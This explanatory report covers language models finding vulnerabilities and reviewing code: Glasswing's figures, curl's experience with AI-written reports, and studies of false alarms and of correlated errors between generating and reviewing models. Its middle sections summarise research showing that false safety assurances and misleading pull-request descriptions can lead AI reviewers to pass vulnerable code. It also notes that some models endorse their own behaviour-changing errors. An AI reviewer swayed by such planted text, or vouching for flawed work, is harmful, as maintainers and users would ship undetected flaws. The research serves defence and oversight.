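Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so the 37,966 figure is not a count of vulnerabilities. Candidates also do not all go through the same stages. Of the 5,087 reports sent to 680 projects, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an outside review and may include false positives. Anthropic has confirmed many other flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

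Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that both figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", and these are among the 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in its post.

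Neither number measures the model's accuracy well. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches. A real flaw can stay unpatched for months for that reason alone.

Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the jump means that the earlier totals counted many flaws more than once. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November, mainly for this reason. VulnCheck also cites the jump, but mistakes it for a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

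### Why a long search does not predict a single review

A programmer who accepts a suggestion needs to know the reviewer's recall, which is how likely it is to catch a flaw in that code if there is one. Recall can't be calculated from Glasswing's totals because nobody knows how many flaws the searched projects contain. Finding 300 flaws would mean a recall of about 94% if there were 320, but 3% if there were 10,000.

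A search can find real flaws in a repository and still miss most of them. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Programmers are unlikely to have introduced most of the 271 between those versions, so the earlier search probably missed most of the flaws that were there. The search with Mythos Preview may also have missed most of the flaws present, and a stronger model could find them.

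A long search also gets many attempts. If one run has a probability *q* of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, then

chance of finding it in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a single run has a 0.5% chance (*q*) of finding the flaw, a thousand runs would find it 99.3% of the time. The OpenBSD search consisted of about a thousand runs, cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The formula only illustrates the effect of repetition, because the runs concentrated on different files and were not all attempts at the same flaw.

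A reviewer of a single edit has the advantage of knowing where to look, which this calculation leaves out. Mythos Preview might catch most flaws in a short diff even if a typical run over a large project finds nothing. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not test Mythos Preview, so its discovery rate on Airbnb's cases is unknown.

The kinds of flaw differ as well. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because tools can confirm them automatically when the program misbehaves. A page that shows a customer someone else's invoice doesn't crash, so an agent can recognise the flaw only by working out who should have access. Anthropic's list of flaws found by Claude models includes one of this sort, a complete login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat, but the list covers only successes, so it can't be used to calculate how often the models find such flaws.

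Benchmarks with a fixed set of known flaws can measure the share that a model finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. This is strong evidence of progress, though Carlini and colleagues caution that models may remember publicly known flaws.

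An empty report is also hard to interpret. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that when a search finds some flaws but not a particular one, this is only weak evidence that the flaw is absent. A large program has too many possible paths for any search to cover, so searches often miss flaws because they never reach the code that contains them. The 12 empty reports from Opus 4.7 are an extreme example, since the agent had not opened any files. The argument is weaker for a short edit, because an agent can read everything relevant, but only if the record of the review shows that it did.

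Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri propose a more direct test, in which engineers write deliberately insecure pull requests for a real repository and never merge them. The researchers would know which flaw each change contained without reconstructing it from the project's history. Mixing in the same number of safe changes would also let them measure the false positive rate.

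## False alarms, scanner notes and ways to check a finding

When a reviewer flags code, someone has to check whether the flaw is real before anyone fixes it. At curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, a team of seven experienced maintainers does this. Curl's lead developer describes their process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). They read the report, question the sender, run any test code that came with it, and decide whether it describes a security flaw, an ordinary bug or no problem at all. If the flaw is real, they agree on a severity and write a first patch. The initial decision usually involves several people and can take hours or days, and most reports turn out not to describe a security flaw.

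### Two coding agents on real web applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) gives an unusually detailed count of false alarms. Semgrep had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini), search 11 open-source web applications for one type of flaw at a time. The applications contain over 800,000 lines of Python in total. Semgrep's researchers then checked all 445 findings by hand and tried most of them on the running application.

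| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real, of those reported | Codex: real, of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another user's data | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server fetch an address the attacker chose | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
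| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

The percentages in the last row are precision. Semgrep calls the remaining 86% and 82% a "false positive rate", but they are shares of the findings, not of the safe code. Like Glasswing's totals, these results can't show recall.

Claude Code did best on flaws that expose another user's data, like the one on the invoice page. Even so, many of its findings of this type looked correct but failed when the researchers tried them, so someone who only read the reports would have accepted too many. Its precision on these flaws also varied between applications, from ten real findings out of ten in one to none out of seven in another.

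When checking for injection flaws, the agents often failed to trace data between files or missed code that already made the data safe. Some of the resulting false alarms were harmless, such as advice to strengthen a database query that was already safe. In other cases, the agent's fix escaped the same HTML twice and broke the page.

Semgrep sells a scanner and did not report how that scanner performed on the same applications. It also told the agents that someone had already reported several flaws of the type in question, which probably encouraged false alarms in applications that had no such flaws. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the precision of current reviewers.

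Results also varied between identical scans, with three runs on one application producing 3, 6 and 11 findings. A team that assumes a flaw is fixed because a later scan doesn't report it could close the report while the flaw is still in the code.

### What happened at curl

At the end of January 2026, curl ended its *bug bounty*, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. During 2025, the project had received more and more plausible but worthless reports written with language models. The share that the maintainers could confirm fell below 5%, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty "gives people too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

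The reports then improved quickly. Curl briefly accepted them on GitHub, then returned to its former platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without offering rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). By April, almost every report involved AI, but junk reports were no longer a problem and the share of reports that were confirmed had risen to 15% or 16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

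Removing the rewards may have driven away the worst senders, but better models probably helped too. Developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision can hardly explain. The workload still grew, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

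Curl's maintainers also reviewed a May scan by Anthropic's Mythos model and accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities it reported (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

In November, curl received 45 more reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects. It uses Mythos and other Claude models, as Gooding (2026) notes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the maintainers' verdicts:

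| Curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Of the 45 November findings, 41 (91%) correctly identified something wrong in the code, but only 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but thinks they label far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the confirmed share. One mistaken report was more dangerous because its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it described.

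The 11% is far below the 94% that outside security firms confirmed among the Glasswing findings they reviewed. Some of that difference probably comes from the groups' different standards for what counts as a real flaw. VulnCheck also objects that OSS Scanner leaves maintainers to validate the findings.

### How one test overruled ten reviewers

Asking more reviewers to check a finding does not always prevent false alarms. Agarwal ran a campaign with more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a nonexistent flaw in the code that handles CMS, a standard format for encrypted messages. All ten agents assigned to review the finding confirmed it, including a more capable one acting as arbiter. The paper's introduction says that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but its detailed account mentions only these ten reviewers.

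The supposed flaw was a *padding oracle*. In CMS, the sender encrypts the message with a random key, then adds *padding*, extra bytes in a fixed format, to that key and encrypts both for the recipient. If the recipient's program reveals whether the padding in an altered message is valid, an attacker can send many altered messages and work out the key from the responses. The cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack of this kind in 1998.

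The agents had assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key and would decrypt the message, which an attacker could tell apart from a failure. This is true only for the original message. In an altered message, even valid padding yields a wrong key, so the message fails a later integrity check. Invalid padding leads to the same failure, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart.

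Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which disproved the finding.

Ten independent reviewers who were each wrong half the time would all endorse a false finding only about once in a thousand cases. These ten shared a mistaken assumption, so the later opinions added almost nothing to the first. The test did not rely on that assumption. It checked whether OpenSSL responded differently to two kinds of altered message, as the finding implied, and OpenSSL responded identically to both.

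Running code is less conclusive when the claim is vague. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the tester chose the wrong input. OSS Scanner sent curl a test program with each finding, and the maintainers still had to decide whether the behaviour helped an attacker. The test can also be faulty. While examining wolfSSL, another encryption library, one of Agarwal's agents wrote a program that appeared to confirm a leak but had detected the result of its own calculation.

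### Trying to refute each finding

After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal made a practical test part of the procedure, which took its final form only during the 31-day campaign:

1. Several agents search different parts of a program. Each has to say why its own finding might not be exploitable.
2. In stage A, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning cannot influence them. A single refutation based on the code is enough to reject the finding.
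3. In stage B, two agents argue for the flaw and three against it. Some receive the full discussion so far and others only the claim.
4. In stage C, an agent tests the finding by running the program. Others challenge its severity rating, and they lowered eight of the nine ratings that Agarwal measured.
5. In stage D, a model from a different family reviews a short summary, in case the earlier agents share a mistake.

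If nobody can test a finding, it may go on to stage D with a warning attached. A person reviews the remaining findings and can overrule the agents.

The agents rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63%, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and the stage figures are slightly inconsistent. About 37 candidates would remain after stage B, and 36 survived the whole process, which leaves only about one later rejection, but Agarwal attributes about five to stage D alone.

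A high rejection rate shows that the procedure is strict, but its rejections can still be wrong. In lcms2, a colour-management library, the agents unanimously rejected an integer overflow because the smallest known file that triggered it was 174 megabytes, which they judged too large for a plausible attack. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller trigger, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw now has a CVE number. Nobody knows how many other real vulnerabilities the procedure discarded.

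Agarwal's work led to four CVEs and cost about $250 in subscription fees. That is good evidence that the approach can produce real findings, but only one person ran it, and nobody removed a stage to see whether it mattered. The practical test has the clearest support because it revealed a mistake that the arguments had not revealed.

Running the code can also check a reviewer's proposed repair. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether five models could tell if a program met its written requirements, using over 700 programming tasks that each had a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected correct solutions, and more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. Jin and Chen therefore propose running the original program and the model's repaired version on the same tests. They studied ordinary correctness, so a security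 version would need tests that include an attack.

### Filtering a scanner's alarms

A reviewer can also check alarms from a rule-based scanner, so it considers only one suspected flaw at a time. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives an example where agents investigate the code behind each Semgrep and Bandit alarm. Only confirmed findings go into a coding agent's repair instructions, which a person can read before the agent starts.

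Many false alarms concern something that cannot happen when the program runs:

```c
if (count == 0) return 0;
return total / count;
```

A scanner that ignores the first line would warn that the second might divide by zero. To dismiss the alarm, a reviewer has to see that the program never reaches the division when `count` is zero. In real software the two lines may be in different functions, with many other conditions between them.

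Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They collected 433 alarms that the company's own scanner had raised in its advertising software, mostly written in C and C++. Each warned of a division by zero, an access outside an array or the use of a null pointer. Tencent's developers had judged 105 to be real bugs and 328 to be false alarms. Checking an alarm took about 10 minutes, or 20 if a second person looked at it.

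The best filter, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions on the path to the suspicious operation. An agent then reads the relevant code and decides whether all of those conditions can be true at once. The table compares it with a plain instruction to judge the alarm and with an instruction to reason step by step:

| Method | Model | Accuracy | Real bugs kept (recall) | False alarms removed |
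|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | GPT-4o | 50% | 66% | 45% |
| Plain instruction | Claude Opus 4 | 40% | 83% | 26% |
| Step-by-step instruction | Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 94% | 25% |
| LLM4PFA | GPT-4o | 93% | 75% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | Qwen-3-Coder | 94% | 79% | 98% |
| LLM4PFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| LLM4PFA | Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 88% | 94% |

The plain instruction was less accurate than dismissing every alarm, which would be 76% accurate on this set. LLM4PFA did far better, but none of its versions reached the 90% recall that the company wanted. Claude Opus 4 exceeded 90% with the step-by-step instruction, but it dismissed only a quarter of the false alarms.

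With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would leave about 112 alarms for people to check instead of 433. At ten minutes each, that cuts the work from 72 hours to 19, but the filter would also discard about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest using it in place of one of the two rounds of human review. They also report that the model's explanation cut the time needed to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three.

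Some caution is needed because Du and some of the same colleagues had designed LLM4PFA. They also left out alarms whose surrounding code was missing or incomplete, which may have made the task easier. The alarms that every method got wrong were in longer functions with more conditions. This kind of filter also cannot recover flaws that the scanner did not report.

### True and false notes about the same code

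Some systems give the reviewer a scanner's output as background for judging the whole function. The output may include assurances as well as alarms, such as a note that the program has already checked a value. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when such notes are false.

They used 916 PrimeVul pairs and eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies. Their own analysis tool listed the risky operations in each function, the checks that protected them, and anything the function did not guarantee. The reviewer then judged the function under one of six conditions:

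- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that a missing check was present, for vulnerable versions
- a false alarm that an existing check was missing, for repaired versions

In the `read_numbers` example, a false assurance would be a note that the vulnerable version limits `n`, and a false alarm would be a note that the repaired version does not. The reviewer can disprove either note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so any difference in the verdicts should come from whether the notes were true.

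Showing the reviewers all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. The reviewers could already see the structure of the code, and their mistakes were mostly in judging what mattered.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven new models, and detection fell significantly in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

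A model that already flags nearly everything has little room to react to another alarm, so accuracy alone could make the two kinds of note look more different than they are. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

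asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If both kinds of note influenced a model equally, the asymmetry would be zero. It averaged 0.16 across the seven new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances made a "safe" verdict 11 points more likely on average, while false alarms made a "vulnerable" verdict 6 points less likely. Liu and Gao chose this analysis before running the seven models, so it is stronger evidence than the results for any single model.

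The 19-point drop is the largest of several uncertain estimates. When Liu and Gao pooled all their data for deepseek-chat and for Alibaba's qwen-plus, false assurances lowered detection by about eight points for each model.

In its explanations, Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm 80% of the time but the false assurance only 28% of the time. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise both. An alarm seems to make the model look for the missing check, while an assurance makes it less likely to look. Proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

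### Checking each note separately

Liu and Gao first tried to solve the problem by changing the wording of the notes. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking worked very well on the functions they had used to choose that wording, but much less well on new ones. They then had the model check every note against the code in a separate call, before the review. The reviewer received the confirmed notes along with a list of those that the code contradicted. The table shows how often the reviewer detected the flaw despite false assurances:

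| Method | Model | Functions | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | deepseek-chat | 83, used to choose it | 64% | 82% |
| New wording | deepseek-chat | 66 new ones | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check | deepseek-chat | 141 new ones | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check | qwen-plus | 141 new ones | 78% | 84% |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is unlikely to be due to chance, and the separate check did not lower its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, both the gain and a five-point drop in detection with true notes could be due to chance. In an earlier comparison, silently removing the contradicted notes helped less than showing them, so the reviewer apparently benefits from being told that a claim is wrong.

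The method doubles the number of calls, and the checker makes mistakes. As the checker, Deepseek-chat rejected only 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the true warnings. A system that deleted every warning the checker rejected could miss real flaws, as Tencent's filters did. Liu and Gao tested single C and C++ functions with notes from their own tool. An agent that can open other files or run the program might behave differently.

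### Comments and pull-request descriptions

Code comments and pull request descriptions can also contain claims that the code is safe. A model that generates code also writes comments for it, so a reviewer may be reading that model's account of what the code does.

Liu and Gao summarise several recent studies of how the information accompanying code affects its review. Shahriar and colleagues found that details such as the author's name or an earlier verdict influenced all eight models they tested. These details affected how readily the models flagged code more than how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that misleading pull-request descriptions could hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from reviewers in production use. The attacker could keep adjusting the text, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary descriptions mislead a reviewer.

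Thornton, by contrast, found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test with 100 code samples. Stronger models may resist this kind of text better, but a test of that size could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The test also used a fixed set of comments, so it doesn't show whether a model would resist an attacker who adapts to its answers.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that hiding the comments from the model was a better defence than telling it to distrust them. Similarly, Liu and Gao got more from a separate check than from new wording. But comments can also help a reviewer find mistakes. In a reply to Stenberg's post, a developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, says that AI tools find places where the code does not do what its comments say. A system could keep that benefit by first reviewing the code without comments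 and then checking each comment against the code, but none of these studies tested this.

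## Errors shared by the generator and the reviewer

A generator and its reviewer have often been trained on much of the same public code, and sometimes they are the same model. The reviewer may therefore regularly miss the kinds of flaws that the generator tends to introduce. Such a *blind spot* can arise by accident from gaps and bad coding practices in ordinary training data, but an attacker could also plant one.

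### How much flawed code gets through

The *escape rate* is the share of generated programs that contain a flaw and still pass review:

escape rate = generator's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate on that generator's flaws

Suppose a generator puts a flaw in 30% of its programs, and the reviewer missed 20% of the flaws in a public benchmark. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 6% of programs will have a flaw the reviewer misses. That estimate may be too low, because the reviewer's miss rate depends on the type of flaw. Suppose the reviewer overlooks 50% of missing permission checks but only 10% of injection flaws. If a quarter of the benchmark's flaws are missing permission checks and the rest are injection flaws, the reviewer overlooks 20% overall. If the generator's flaws are split evenly between the two types, the reviewer overlooks 30% of them, and 9% of programs have an undetected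 flaw.

A reviewer's average accuracy on a benchmark applies to generated code only if the generator makes the same mix of mistakes as the programmers whose code is in the benchmark.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

A second reviewer lowers the escape rate only by catching flaws that the first one misses. If the two miss shares *a* and *b* of the flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

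chance that both miss a flaw = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The errors are independent when *r* is 0, and when it is 1 both miss exactly the same flaws, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal. The table gives the results for two reviewers that each miss 20% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of safe code. The calculation assumes that 5% of the code is vulnerable, that a flag from either reviewer counts, and that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

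| Error correlation | Flaws that both miss | Safe code that at least one flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 1, the second review adds nothing. Two reviewers with independent errors would together miss only a fifth as many flaws as one reviewer, but they would raise nearly twice as many false alarms because they would mistakenly flag different code.

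Errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. If no reviewer misses the easier half of all flaws and every reviewer misses 40% of the harder half, each reviewer misses 20% overall. Two reviewers would both miss the same 8% of flaws, twice what independence predicts, even if their errors on the hard flaws were unrelated. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25. Switching to a different model would not remove this part of the correlation, though extra information that makes the hard flaws easier might.

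### Models reviewing their own code

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux proved flaws in 36% of their 250 programs. When each of the five models reviewed its own flawed programs, 19 of the 89 completed reviews (21%) missed the flaw. Multiplying the two rates gives an escape rate of about 8%, which is the share of all programs with a proved flaw that self-review would miss.

| Model | Own flawed programs recognised | Flawed programs missed, as a share of the 50 it wrote |
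|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 12% |

All five models produced a similar number of proved flaws, so the differences in the last column come almost entirely from the reviews. The ranking is uncertain because there are fewer than 20 programs per model.

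The test shows that a model can often detect flaws in its own code. Asking for secure code had much less effect. When Blain and Noiseux added security instructions to the original tasks, the share of programs that their analyser flagged fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *SPLASH* (2026) argues that such results occur because a model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it while writing. Its method has a model reread the finished program under an instruction to review security, and measures how unlikely the model is to reproduce each token. It then subtracts the same measure taken under an instruction to review style, which should leave only the security concerns. Either the generator or another model can do the rereading.

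However, Blain and Noiseux did not have other models review the same programs, so the 19 missed flaws could be blind spots of the models that wrote them or flaws that any reviewer would find hard to detect. The study also included no safe programs, so Mistral Large's perfect score could come from skill or from flagging every program.

A reviewer that flags nearly everything can score well on a test made up mostly of vulnerable programs. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* and concluded that most identify vulnerable code well but still write it. Their detection test had 531 programs, 477 of them vulnerable. GPT-4o had a recall of 99.6%, but its recall and F1 score together imply that it also flagged 52 of the 54 safe programs. Two small models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, had perfect recall and the same F1 score as a reviewer that flags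 all 531 programs. The test is therefore poor evidence that these models recognise flaws they would write themselves.

A model can also miss a mistake in code it has just written. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a Qwen model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. In its reasoning, the model listed `#` and `?` as characters the prefix must not contain, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. The model then reread the draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered it unchanged. An attacker could enter `evil.com#` and make the server contact `evil.com`, because everything after the `#` is not part of the host name.

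Han and colleagues used a rule-based scanner to check the draft while the model was still reasoning and insert a warning that named the flaw. On tasks where the two models they tested normally wrote insecure code, the share of secure, working programs rose from under 15% to between 73% and 98%. They had tuned the scanner's rules to the benchmarks, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. Still, the models could repair the flaws once a source outside their own reasoning identified them, much as GPT-4o repaired the open redirect after a hint.

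### Endorsing a change in behaviour

A review in a separate session doesn't always help either. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert short Python 2 programs to Python 3 without changing what they do. Division is a typical trap, because `5/2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. The researchers ran every conversion to see whether its results had changed. They then showed each model its own conversion, without saying who wrote it, and asked whether the behaviour was the same.

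On the 20 programs designed to test such traps, the models changed the behaviour in 262 of 660 attempts. They endorsed 83 of those 262 changes, or 32%. The average hides enormous differences, as these five anonymised models show:

| Model | Conversions that changed behaviour, of 60 | Changes that the same model endorsed | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 42% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 45% |
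| M4 | 22 | 18 | 30% |
| M5 | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| M9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

M5 made the most mistakes of the 11 models and endorsed none of those mistakes. M1, M2 and M4 account for 70 of the 83 endorsements. In one review, M1 correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions of Python, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the new program used the same division sign.

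Six of the 11 models endorsed none of their own mistakes, so self-review doesn't always fail. A team would have to test its own model, and the test should include correct conversions, since a model that rejected everything would also endorse no mistakes. These mistakes are not security flaws, although a conversion that changes a calculation could introduce one. No model reviewed another model's conversions, so the study can't show whether a different reviewer would have done better.

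### Adding a reviewer from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that compared same-model review with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each, for a total of 150. The same-model reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session that contained only the finished work. The strongest outside reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

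Two same-model reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One same-model review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and they had 35 in common. Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 for independent reviewers with the same miss rates. By the formula above, the error correlation was about 0.31.

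The mixed pair may have done better because the models differ or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with a pair of GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artefacts for which all the reviews succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher alone than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

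The headline figures also come from a favourable combination of runs. Claude's three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 of the planted errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of them, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It may have undercounted Claude's findings, because many of Claude's reviews were in English while the list of errors was in Korean.

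The choice of errors is a more serious limit on what the study shows about shared blind spots. Claude inserted the errors on purpose, so they may not be mistakes it makes unknowingly. They were also general errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, and only ten artefacts, a third of the total, were code. On those ten, same-model review had the highest F1 score, 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it does not support the idea that a model is especially bad at reviewing its own programs.

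### Which model writes and which one reviews

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) used errors that arose naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote solutions to 116 competition programming problems, then reviewed their own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version, either unchanged or corrected.

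| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Without review, 71.6% of Codex's programs and 91.4% of Claude's were correct. Both reviewers improved Codex's programs significantly. Neither reviewer improved Claude's programs, and review by Codex made them significantly worse.

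If a fault counts as caught only when the reviewer fixes it, Claude missed 21% of the faults in Codex's programs and 70% of those in its own. Codex also missed 70% of the faults in Claude's programs, so the gap is probably due to the difficulty of the ten problems that Claude got wrong, not to a blind spot for its own errors. As a generator improves, its remaining errors may be the hardest for reviewers to catch, so its escape rate could fall more slowly than its flaw rate. Ten faulty programs are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and a reviewer may sometimes have noticed a fault but failed to repair it.

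Codex did more harm as a reviewer of Claude's work. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests. The instruction to return a complete program may have encouraged such rewrites. A security reviewer that only comments on code would not break it directly, but a programmer might act on a mistaken comment.

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex's programs and leaving Claude's own programs as they are. This advice applies to these two models on self-contained problems with a clear right answer. The researchers did not test for security flaws, and a program can solve a competition problem correctly and still be unsafe when given hostile input.

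### How similar the errors of different models are

General evidence suggests that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

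Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first set, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Some of the effect of accuracy may come from questions whose official answer is wrong or ambiguous, on which accurate models would agree.

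This measure does not translate directly into code review. Two reviewers that both wrongly pass a program have necessarily given the same answer, so the useful question is how often they are wrong about the same program. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called *error consistency*, which captures this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

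Agreement here is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and expected agreement is the share if their errors were independent. When two reviewers have the same miss rate and are tested only on vulnerable code, error consistency equals the correlation *r* in the formula for joint misses.

Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for which wrong answers models chose and how confident they were. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A reviewer might be lenient in the same way towards code from a similar generator. However, the results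 are correlations from general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and the models are now old.

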